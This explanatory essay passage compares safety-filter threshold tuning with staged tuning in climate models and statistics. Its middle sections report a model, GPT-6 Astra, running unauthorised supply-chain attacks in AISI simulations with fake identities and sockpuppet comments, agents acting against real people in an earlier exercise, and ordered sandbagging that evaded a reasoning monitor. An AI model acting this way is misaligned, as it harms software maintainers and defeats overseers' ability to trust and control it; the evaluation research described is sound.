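**Grouping.** Next, she checks whether a lower threshold would help. Most of the missed riddles score between 0.01 and 0.03, along with many ordinary questions. That range contains 2,500 requests, 50 of them harmful, so an average score of 0.02 is calibrated for the range as a whole. But 47 of the 55 riddles in the range are harmful, compared with 3 of the 2,445 other requests. To catch those riddles, the company would have to lower the threshold to about 0.01, which would flag more than 28% of harmless requests. This is a ranking failure, so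 the company needs to change the scores.

She applies the threshold of 0.20 to 5,000 new harmless requests from real users. The filter flags 600 of them, or 12%, instead of the intended 4%. Raising the threshold to 0.35 brings the rate back to 4% but lowers detection on the original test set to 86%.

Finally, to find faults the test set doesn't cover, she has a stronger model rank the filter's verdicts on 20,000 unlabelled requests and reads the 200 most doubtful. She finds 31 missed harmful requests, 12 of them in a coded slang absent from the test set. A random sample of 200 contains only one miss, so the ranking saved her a lot of reading. The ranking does not measure how many misses remain in the other 19,800.

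The company should train the filter on riddles and coded slang, holding back some of each for testing, before it sets the threshold on real traffic. The scores can't show how much harm the 53 missed riddles could have done, because that depends on whether the language model behind the filter would have answered them.

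## Testing the model with its safety layers switched off

The auditor can find out by turning the filter off and sending the 53 riddles to the language model. If the model refuses 50 of them, the filter's fault does little harm for now. But if it answers 50 with working instructions, the filter failed when it was the only safeguard that could have stopped those answers.

### Three versions of the same model

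A thorough test compares three versions:

- The complete system is what users get, with every safeguard running.
- With the external classifiers off, the model has only its own refusal training to stop it from answering.
- A helpful-only model has no refusal training either, because the developer left it out or undid it.

The invented figures below show how many of 1,000 dangerous requests get a correct, usable answer from each version of three different models.

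| Model | Helpful-only | Classifiers off | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Refuses well | 600 | 8 | 6 |
| Relies on its classifiers | 600 | 300 | 6 |

Testing the complete system can't distinguish these models. Turning off the classifiers reveals the model that relies on them, since a strict threshold may have been hiding its weak refusals. Only testing the helpful-only version shows whether a model that gives few dangerous answers lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and trains away the refusals, because they would then get 8 answers from the model with little dangerous knowledge and 600 from either of the others.

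The complete system still needs its own test, because only that test can show how many harmless requests the combined safeguards block, or whether a wrong setting has left the classifiers off, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A developer who repeats the classifiers-off test after every update will notice when a new model has become worse at refusing, before anyone lowers the filter's threshold to compensate.

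### Reading the results together

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The four researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. By a pre-mitigation model they mean one that refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model has had safety training, filters or both. They described four possible combinations of results:

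| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous abilities found | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Possibly safe behind the company's own interface, if the company protects the weights |
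| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Unsafe to deploy until the safeguards improve |

The second row describes a fault that does no damage yet. A company that tested only for dangerous abilities would find none and might reuse the same weak safeguards in its next model.

Two sets of results are not quite enough to find masked faults, though. The invented model that refuses well and the one that relies on its classifiers both belong in the third row, because "after safeguards" combines refusal training with filters. Telling the two models apart requires a result with the classifiers off and the refusal training intact.

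Bowen and colleagues tested their scheme on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a guardrail flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%.

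With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, but it was still clearly worse than the other three. A model's row also depends on the accuracy threshold for dangerous abilities. GPT-4o is in the bottom row if the threshold is 60%, but moves up to the second if it is 80%, because none of the four models then counts as having dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues presented the results at both thresholds, and their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls the thresholds arbitrary.

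One objection to Bowen and colleagues' proposal is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses harmful requests. They replied that the test results should also guide decisions about later models and prepare companies for safeguards that fail. A more practical objection is that a company may have to build a helpful-only model for the test, and that model could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues accepted this risk and recommended strict controls on access.

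### What developers report

In their 2025 survey, Bowen and colleagues found that only OpenAI had published detailed results for a model, o1, both before and after safeguards were applied. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities, but had not said how often these versions refused or reported results with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Meta had published one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 helped people with weapons of mass destruction. Alibaba had reported a brief test of refusals for Qwen, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests at all. Labels were also unreliable, since some models that Meta had tested "without guardrails" for cybersecurity still refused requests.

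OpenAI has continued to publish results from tests run without the outer safeguards. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful conversations on the model alone, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. It also tested resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the public product. Lowering a classifier threshold can't improve either set of results, which rules out one way of hiding faults in the model. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI's competitors have done the same.

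The card also shows how refusals can distort a test of ability. On 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

The adjusted score counts 54 of the 60 answers as correct, up from 38. It is an upper bound, because the model would probably have got some of the extra 16 wrong. But ten more correct answers would have been enough to reach 80%, and if the model had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%. A reader who saw only the first score could have mistaken withheld answers for a lack of knowledge.

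### The safety gap across model sizes

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, so its refusal training and any gaps in its knowledge are the only protection left. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that tests such a model before and after the removal of its refusal training. They defined the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities", which they estimated as

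effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions related to weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The researchers wrote 1,111 such requests with another model's help, including 283 about biological weapons. They multiplied accuracy by compliance because they knew of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

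The tests covered Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%.

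The next table applies 5% and 95% compliance to the smallest and largest Llama models, to show what this does to the product.

| Llama model | Accuracy | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |

With safeguards on, the two models look almost equally safe, but their refusals hide a large difference in how many questions they can answer correctly. The difference is probably larger than the table shows, because each question has four possible answers and random guessing would get 25% right. After a standard correction, the share of questions a model can answer without guessing is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest.

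The product is still a rough measure. A model that can pick the right answer from four options may be unable to write usable instructions, and the requests it answers may be the ones it is least able to answer well. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

Tests without classifiers can also show what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install.

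Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and gave the model a security task with a limited set of permitted targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside that set in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

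Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack carried out in an isolated environment, so no real project was affected. After receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, the model proposed an unauthorised attack, chose a piece of outside software and wrote malicious code for it. It invented identities, sent harmless contributions to the project and used other false accounts to post supportive comments. The reviewer then approved the malicious code.

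Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain all of the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, in some cases even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Clearer instructions didn't remove the fault either, because the model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

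GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of completed attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol's may partly reflect greater ability, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose both models started an attack in 35% of runs, but GPT-6 Astra finished 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 18%. They would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, despite being equally willing. Ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activities in general at a higher rate.

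OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

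The 29.2% rate applies to one kind of scenario, in which the model had a hacking task and had learned of earlier failures. It does not estimate how often the public product attacks anyone. Ordinary users rarely create those conditions, and the public product has classifiers designed to block this behaviour and a separate monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools. The rate in the same scenario would be about 0.6% if these safeguards stopped 98% of the attacks, and about 15% if they stopped half. Measuring the actual rate would require running the scenario again with the safeguards on.

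Even at a rate of 0.6%, the model itself would behave the same way. A company that tested only the complete system could adjust the classifiers until attacks almost disappeared and never learn that its model goes beyond its instructions. AISI said classifiers may not be enough without isolation and monitoring, and warned that these two could become less reliable as models improve.

In a later AISI test in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again without safeguards, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This time AISI had asked for the break-in, so the result measures the models' ability and doesn't show whether they respect limits. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports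 OpenAI's reply that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't change what the test found about the models' ability.

### Limits of removing safeguards

A helpful-only model can differ from the public model in more than its refusals. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals to test. Removing the refusals afterwards can damage the model. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, one removal method typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another had little effect. A low score after removal may therefore reflect this damage and understate what the public model can do.

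Few outsiders can run these tests on commercial models. Bowen and colleagues recommended that companies give government institutes access to versions without safeguards, under strict security. Even an institute can lose control of such a test. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled the classifiers in an earlier exercise to measure underlying ability and gave the agents live internet access to download tools, but did not tell them explicitly how they could use that access. Some agents then took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI published an incident report. AISI ran the December test without internet access.

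Models may also recognise that they are in a test, which AISI called the main limitation of its September results. A model that notices the simulation might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because nothing in it is real, so the results could be biased in either direction.

A model can also distort tests of its ability by deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had ordered the deception, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch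 the model if it did. Switching off the classifiers and refusals would not help, because they don't cause the lower score.

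## Staged tuning in climate models and statistics

For decades, climate modellers have tuned the parts of a model separately, joined them, and then adjusted a few numbers until the whole model performed acceptably. If this order kept the final adjustments from hiding faults, we should see that in their record. Statisticians have studied the same problem in examples small enough to solve exactly.

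### From single clouds to the whole planet

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide. Most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, called parameterizations. These formulas contain parameters, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall, whose values are often uncertain. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, describe three levels of tuning:

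1. Modellers tune a single process, such as the formation of small clouds, often in a model of one column of air.
2. They combine processes into components, such as the atmosphere and the ocean, and tune each one alone. An ocean model, for example, runs with imposed winds and rain instead of a simulated atmosphere.
3. They couple the components and make final adjustments to the whole system.

The main target is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The sun supplies about 340 watts per square metre, and the planet loses nearly as much through reflected sunlight and infrared radiation. The difference, about 0.5 watts, mostly warms the ocean. An error of 1 watt typically changes a coupled model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees, so modellers have to get the balance almost exactly right. They commonly adjust it in the atmosphere component first, using observed sea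 temperatures, and then check whether the coupled model settles at a realistic temperature.

Modellers use the fall speed of ice crystals as one of their tuning parameters. If crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more infrared radiation to space. They choose a speed at which the absorbed sunlight and the lost infrared nearly balance.

In a 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 said they adjusted parameters to obtain properties such as this balance, and 70% rated the balance a decisive target. Only 44% used single-column models for tuning, so many centres may skip much of the first stage. Hourdin and colleagues explain that tuning one process alone is often difficult because the processes interact so strongly.

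### Compensating errors

Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but this figure is uncertain by several watts, so tuning the clouds can hide a fault elsewhere in a climate model. If the code that calculates radiation makes the planet absorb 3 watts per square metre too much, a modeller can cancel the error by making the clouds cool 15% more. The energy balance then looks right, and the observations are too imprecise to rule out the stronger cloud cooling.

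Climate modellers call these compensating errors. Hourdin and colleagues report that some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because they know that adjusting parameters also compensates for defects in the formulas, many of them unknown. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, describe how the ICON model reached a reasonable net balance only by overestimating both incoming and outgoing radiation.

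Compensating errors can also make repairs look like mistakes. If a team corrects the 3-watt error in the radiation code but keeps the exaggerated clouds, the model is 3 watts out of balance and its temperature drifts by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, so it scores worse even though its code is better. Hourdin and colleagues warn that heavier tuning makes it harder to show that a change has improved a model, which can slow the improvement of models.

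Nor does matching the past guarantee a good forecast. Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming ΔT from a gradual change in the energy balance as

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here F is the forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap minus the cooling from aerosols (fine particles in the air). The denominator is the heat that the planet passes to space and the deep ocean for each degree of warming, which averages about 2 watts per square metre per degree in climate models. The table compares two invented models, with all forcings in watts per square metre.

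| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| κ − λ | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.86 °C |
| Warming with greenhouse forcing of 6 and no aerosols | 3.0 °C | 4.3 °C |

Models A and B fit the temperature record equally well, but their predictions for a future with cleaner air differ by 1.3 degrees. If A is right, B contains two errors that have cancelled out so far but will no longer do so in cleaner air.

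In 2007, Kiehl found that climate models with high sensitivity to greenhouse gases tended to have low total forcing, which suggests that some teams had tuned towards the known warming, deliberately or not. But tuning may not be the only cause. *Radiative and precipitation processes make it easier to match the temperature record* (2025) reports a similar offset between aerosol effects and cloud feedback in simulations that nobody had tuned to the historical record.

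Tuning can also expose a fault. An American model, GFDL CM3, warmed too little over the twentieth century. After finalizing it, its developers found that lowering one threshold, the droplet size at which cloud water turns to rain, made the warming more realistic. But the improvement required a droplet size smaller than observations support. Hourdin and colleagues recommend treating such a value as a sign of a structural error, a defect in the formulas that no choice of parameters removes. They say the same of a parameter that needs different values in different regions, much as Fomin's attack detector needed different thresholds for different sources.

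They still consider some compensation unavoidable, and even desirable, because a model with the wrong energy balance gets most other things wrong too. They ask modellers to document what they tuned and to reject any final setting that would be unacceptable in a study of the individual process. There is some evidence that attention to individual processes helps. *Better calibration of cloud parameterizations and subgrid effects increases the fidelity* describes a recalibration of the American E3SM atmosphere model that improved the global simulation by focusing on the realism of its processes.

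### An experiment with a planted fault

Proving that one error is compensating for another is usually hard because nobody knows the true errors. In *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, a manuscript submitted to a journal, Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque avoided this problem by using a fault they already understood.

Sunlight enters and leaves clouds through their sides. When the sun is low, light hitting the sides makes small clouds brighter, and when the sun is overhead, light leaking out makes them dimmer. Many radiation codes ignore this, so they make small clouds too dim by around 10 watts per square metre under a low sun and too bright by a similar amount at noon.

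The researchers used two versions of a radiation code, one that included the effects of cloud sides and one that did not. They ran each version on small cumulus clouds from a single-column model, leaving the radiation code fixed and tuning 13 cloud and convection parameters over 30 rounds, with 130 settings in each. Four cloud scenes at three sun heights gave 12 targets for reflected sunlight. The reference values came from simulations with a resolution of 25 metres, in which a separate program traced the paths of light through the clouds.

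The tuning did not constrain the clouds themselves, so they could become inaccurate if that helped to match the sunlight. Cloud cover, measured as the largest share of any one layer that clouds cover, ranged from 3% to 11% in the reference scenes and averaged 6.4%.

| Settings of the radiation code | Side effects | Target | Average error in reflected sunlight, W/m² | Average error in cloud share, percentage points |
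|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with side effects | Yes | Three sun heights | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Best with side effects | No | Three sun heights | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Compromise | Yes | Three sun heights | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Compromise | No | Three sun heights | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Compromise | Yes | Average over eight sun heights | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Compromise | No | Average over eight sun heights | 0.8 | 4.8 |

In the first pair of rows, removing the side effects raised the cloud error from 1.6 to 9.4 percentage points, which is larger than the true cloud share. Even with the correct clouds, the faulty code underestimated the light reflected under a low sun, by as much as 20.5 watts in one scene. Tuning reduced that error to about 15 watts by adding cloud. It could not reduce it further because the extra cloud had already made the reflection at noon about 15 watts too strong.

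This comparison exaggerates the effect of leaving out the side effects, because the code's other settings suited the version that included them. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues therefore looked for compromise settings that worked tolerably with and without the side effects. This is similar to testing a language model with and without its filter. With these settings, the version without the side effects still produced nearly twice as much error in the clouds as the full version.

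The last pair of rows is the most useful for judging safety figures. When the target was average sunlight over eight heights of the sun, the errors at noon and at low sun largely cancelled. The faulty version met the target to within about 1 watt, so the average hid the fault. But meeting the target no longer required distorting the clouds, and their error was only about one percentage point greater than with the full code. With detailed targets, the fault was visible in the score, but tuning to compensate for it distorted a sound component. A developer who adds more detailed targets therefore needs to check that tuning to meet them hasn't made another part of the model less accurate.

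The experiment covers one column of air, two types of weather and a single deliberate fault. A full climate model has many other processes that could absorb the error. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by working in stages, tuning the clouds directly first and the radiation balance afterwards. They add that if the clouds can't compensate for a faulty radiation code, another part of the model may do so.

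### Ruling out settings

A team that tunes one process at a time usually picks the best value for each parameter and takes it to the next stage. If that value is good only because it cancels an error, the later stages inherit the error. To avoid this, modellers can use history matching, in which they rule out the settings that are clearly wrong and carry all the others forward.

For each setting, they calculate an implausibility score I from every target:

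I = largest value of |r − μ| / √(σ² + T²)

Here r is the reference value and μ is the model's predicted result. The prediction usually comes from an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in trained on a limited number of real runs, and σ is the prediction's uncertainty. T is the error the modeller will tolerate. She rules out the setting if I exceeds a limit, typically between 2 and 3. She then runs the model at some of the remaining settings, trains a better emulator and repeats the process.

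Suppose the target is 100 watts, the emulator predicts 112 with an uncertainty of 2, and the tolerance is 3.5. Then I = 12 / √(4 + 12.25), which is about 3.0. A modeller with a limit of 2.5 would rule the setting out.

If no setting survives, changing the parameters can't bring the model's error within the tolerance. CLIMERI (2024), a French climate-modelling group, describes in slides how researchers used history matching to separate calibration errors from structural errors. In one case, the atmosphere model ARPEGE-Climat performed badly for the cold, stable air near the ground in Antarctica, and the researchers varied seven parameters over nine rounds. Audouin and colleagues reported in 2021 that some settings did reproduce the reference, so the formulas were adequate. The fault was in the chosen values, which in a classifier would be an operating-point failure.

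Modellers had tuned a related French climate model, CNRM-CM6-1, in stages without such a test. In slides for a workshop at ECMWF, the European centre for weather forecasts, Roehrig described how they tuned each component by hand before coupling, one or two parameters at a time. He noted that it was difficult to distinguish the model's true limits from poor calibration.

History matching has its own weakness, because the modeller chooses the tolerance T. In the cloud experiment, the researchers needed a tolerance of 3.5 watts for the code with side effects and 9 watts for the faulty code. A modeller who starts with a tolerance of 9 watts will find settings that pass for both and may never suspect a fault.

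In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) argue against widening the tolerance in this way. Suppose a model matches the observed temperature when a parameter is 0.3, but can't match the observed rainfall at any value and comes closest at 0.9. With a wide enough tolerance, the search will settle on a compromise such as 0.6, which makes the temperature worse and still gets the rainfall wrong. Their method detects that the model can't match the rainfall, drops that target, and sets the parameter from the temperature. It drops targets one at a time, starting with the worst, and shows which of the remaining ones determined each parameter.

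The method was tested on 34 parameters of CAM6, an American atmosphere model, starting from 100 runs. To keep the search manageable, it was split into many searches over two parameters each, and the results were combined. Some of the new settings had lower errors than the defaults on several measures. In controlled tests, tolerating structural error pushed the parameters towards values that compensated for it. The method uses targets for separate bands of latitude because opposite errors in two regions can cancel in a global average.

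Finding no acceptable settings doesn't always mean that the model is faulty. Yang and colleagues point out that if each of five parameters has to fall in a window covering 5% of its original range, only about one random setting in three million will qualify. A search through one million settings will probably find none, so they search more densely before concluding that the model is at fault.

Dropping a target is safe only if someone records that it was dropped. The rainfall error is still there, but the modellers now know where to look for it. A company that dropped riddles about poisons from its test set because no threshold could catch them would be making the same choice, and it would hide the fault unless it also reported the missing category.

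### A straight line through a curve

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan showed in 2014 how a wrong model can produce a precise but wrong parameter. Their example is a simple machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line, work = θ × effort, where θ is the machine's efficiency before friction. The real machine loses a growing share of its work to friction:

work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + effort / 20)

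The true value of θ is 0.65. With eleven measurements evenly spaced at efforts from 0.2 to 4, and a typical error of 0.01, the best line has a slope of about 0.563. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.560 to 0.565, well below the true value. With 61 measurements, the interval is less than half as wide and is centred on 0.565, so the extra data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

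The wrong efficiency also gives better predictions than the true one within the range of the data. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. The fitted line gives 2.25, while a line with the true efficiency gives 2.60. An engineer who judges the model by its predictions would therefore prefer the wrong value. But if someone oils the machine and removes the friction, it will do 2.60 units of work, and the fitted line will still give 2.25.

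A plot of the errors would have shown her the curve, which isn't visible in the parameter or its interval. At an effort of 4, the line is too high by about eight times the measurement error, and near the middle of the range it is too low.

Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan had proposed a remedy in 2001, which is to include the model's own error in the equation:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

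The term δ(x) is the discrepancy, a flexible curve that represents the model's error at x. Its weakness is that a change in δ can offset a change in θ. The analyst can choose an efficiency of 0.50 and use δ to add the missing work, or choose 0.65 and use δ to subtract the friction. Both choices fit the measurements equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that adding a flexible δ corrected the predictions within the range of the data but did not by itself recover the true efficiency. To recover it, they also had to include realistic information about the discrepancy, such as that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. That information has to come from outside the data. The tolerance T in history matching is a crude form of the same idea, because it specifies how large the model's error might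 be but not its shape.

### Cutting feedback

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, all the evidence can influence every parameter, so one faulty part of a model can distort estimates that depend on good data. In 2009, Fei Liu, Maria Bayarri and James Berger examined a way to prevent this, which they called modularization. The analyst estimates the trusted part from its own data, then passes the result to the suspect part and blocks any influence in the other direction. Statisticians also call this cutting feedback.

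Suppose the true temperature is 0 degrees. A trusted instrument takes 100 readings that average 0, each with a typical error of 1. A second instrument reads one degree too high, and its 1,000 readings average 1. The analyst believes any such bias is typically about 0.1. The table gives her estimates.

| Analysis | Temperature | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Bias of second instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
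| All evidence together | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Feedback cut | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| True value | 0 | | 1 |

The joint analysis splits the disagreement between the two instruments. Its temperature estimate is wrong, yet less uncertain than the correct estimate from the cut analysis, and it puts the bias at half its true size. Cutting the feedback keeps the temperature estimate accurate and recovers most of the bias.

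The protection has two drawbacks. If the second instrument had been as good as the analyst believed, using it would have reduced the uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.07, and the cut forgoes that reduction. The cut result also no longer follows from a single probability model of all the data, which can make it harder to calculate and interpret.

The analyst must also know which part to trust. If the first instrument reads a degree too high and the second is accurate, the cut analysis estimates the temperature as 1 and wrongly attributes a bias of −0.91 to the second.

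Fixing a classifier and then choosing its threshold is a cut of this kind. Information flows only from the scores to the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't distort the scores. But a fault in the scores carries over to the threshold, and the developer may then choose a threshold that hides it. Tuning in stages therefore doesn't protect the final figures from errors in the earlier part, unless somebody tests that part before moving on.

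### The erosion of modularity

Each part can be tested first only if the parts remain separate enough. The philosophers of science Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that complex climate models gradually lose this separation.

The parts of a climate model interact constantly, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one part and replace it, as a modular design should allow. A new cloud scheme rarely works well at first with an existing ocean and radiation code, so the team adjusts it or the other parts until the whole model performs acceptably. After many rounds, each part contains adjustments that make sense only in combination with the others. A good cloud scheme may therefore do badly in another model, and a poor one may do well because the other parts have been tuned around it. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that modellers often can't tell which part is responsible for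 a result, so they can only judge the model as a whole. They also expected models from different centres to stay different, since each has its own history of adjustments.

The cloud experiment supports the first part of this argument. Even with perfect clouds as input, the radiation code with side effects performed best with settings that stacked cloud layers too neatly above one another. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues took this as a sign of compensation inside the code. But they also considered that such parameters may have meaning only within their own code and no single correct value. If so, a strange value in one part is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

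The evidence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that blame can't be assigned. The same experiment traced the excess cloud to the radiation code by changing one part and holding the rest fixed, and history matching ruled out the formulas as the cause in the Antarctic case. Both methods needed a trusted reference for the part in question, and the cloud experiment also started from a known fault. When modelers lack such help, Lenhard and Winsberg's pessimism is closer to what Roehrig described.

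### How far the comparison carries

A climate parameter acts inside the model. Changing the fall speed of ice crystals, for example, changes the clouds, which change the sunlight, the temperature and the winds. A safety threshold acts only on the final decision and leaves the classifier's scores unchanged. Tuning it therefore can't damage a component the way the faulty radiation code damaged the clouds, and it doesn't erode modularity while the classifier stays fixed.

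The errors also add up differently. In an energy balance, an excess of 3 watts cancels a shortfall of 3 watts. But a missed harmful request doesn't cancel a blocked harmless one, so a threshold that compensates for a weak category normally shows up as more false positives. The two-layer case is closer to the climate models, because a stricter filter can exactly offset a weaker language model.

Unlike climate modellers, developers of safety filters face attackers who search for the conditions under which two errors stop cancelling.

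The comparison becomes much closer when developers adjust more than a threshold. If they retrain a filter mainly on the requests that the current language model answers, the filter will fit that model's weaknesses and may work badly with the next model. The filter and the model are then tuned to each other, like the clouds and the radiation code. Machine-learning engineers call this dependence entanglement.

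## Staged tuning in machine-learning systems

The rule against tuning a threshold on a classifier's training data separates threshold tuning from training. It guards against overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training examples.

Suppose the average harmful and harmless scores are four standard deviations apart on the training data but only three apart on new data. A developer who wants to catch 95% of harmful requests and uses the training data will choose a threshold of 2.355, by the earlier bell-curve formula. That threshold catches only 74% of new harmful requests. With new data, she would choose 1.355, which catches 95%, and she would learn that it also flags 8.8% of harmless requests.

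A team with little data can use cross-validation. By default, scikit-learn's tuning tool divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests thresholds on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. In one of the guide's examples, a tuned classifier has an F1 of 0.88 on its training data and 0.86 in cross-validation.

Separate data can't reveal a fault that is present in both sets. If neither set contains riddles about poisons, the classifier's failure on riddles affects neither figure. Wrong labels are worse because they can make a poor classifier look better than a good one. For example, if the people who labelled the data mistook riddles for harmless word games, 50 of the 1,000 "harmless" examples in the tuning set might really be dangerous riddles. A good classifier that flags all 50, and 1% of the rest, will appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%.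 A poor one that lets the riddles through will appear to have a rate of about 1%. A team that followed the rule perfectly would still choose the poor one.

### Corrections on top of corrections

Stages tend to multiply once a system is in use. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe how this goes wrong. In one pattern, the correction cascade, a team has a model that almost suits a new task and trains a small second model to correct its output, because that is quicker than building a new one. Later, somebody adds another model to correct the corrected output.

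Suppose a filter scores medical questions 0.20 too high, and a correction model has learned to subtract 0.20 from them. Another team then retrains the filter to score medical questions correctly, but the correction model still subtracts 0.20. A dangerous question that should score 0.90 now scores 0.70, and the system lets it through because the blocking threshold is 0.80. Retraining improved the filter but made the system's results worse, so anyone who judges by those results will want to undo it. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. Climate modellers have the same problem when they correct a radiation code and the temperature starts to drift.

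They suggested either giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, so that it learns the correction itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the new task.

Similarly, Sculley and colleagues warned that a threshold set by hand may be wrong once the model has trained on new data, and that updating many thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone. They pointed to software that learns the thresholds from held-out data instead. They also recommended monitoring whether the share of items that a model labels positive matches the share that are positive. This check helps detect sudden changes, but they acknowledged that a model that ignores its input can pass it. For example, if 2% of requests are harmful, a filter that flags a random 2% of requests would pass.

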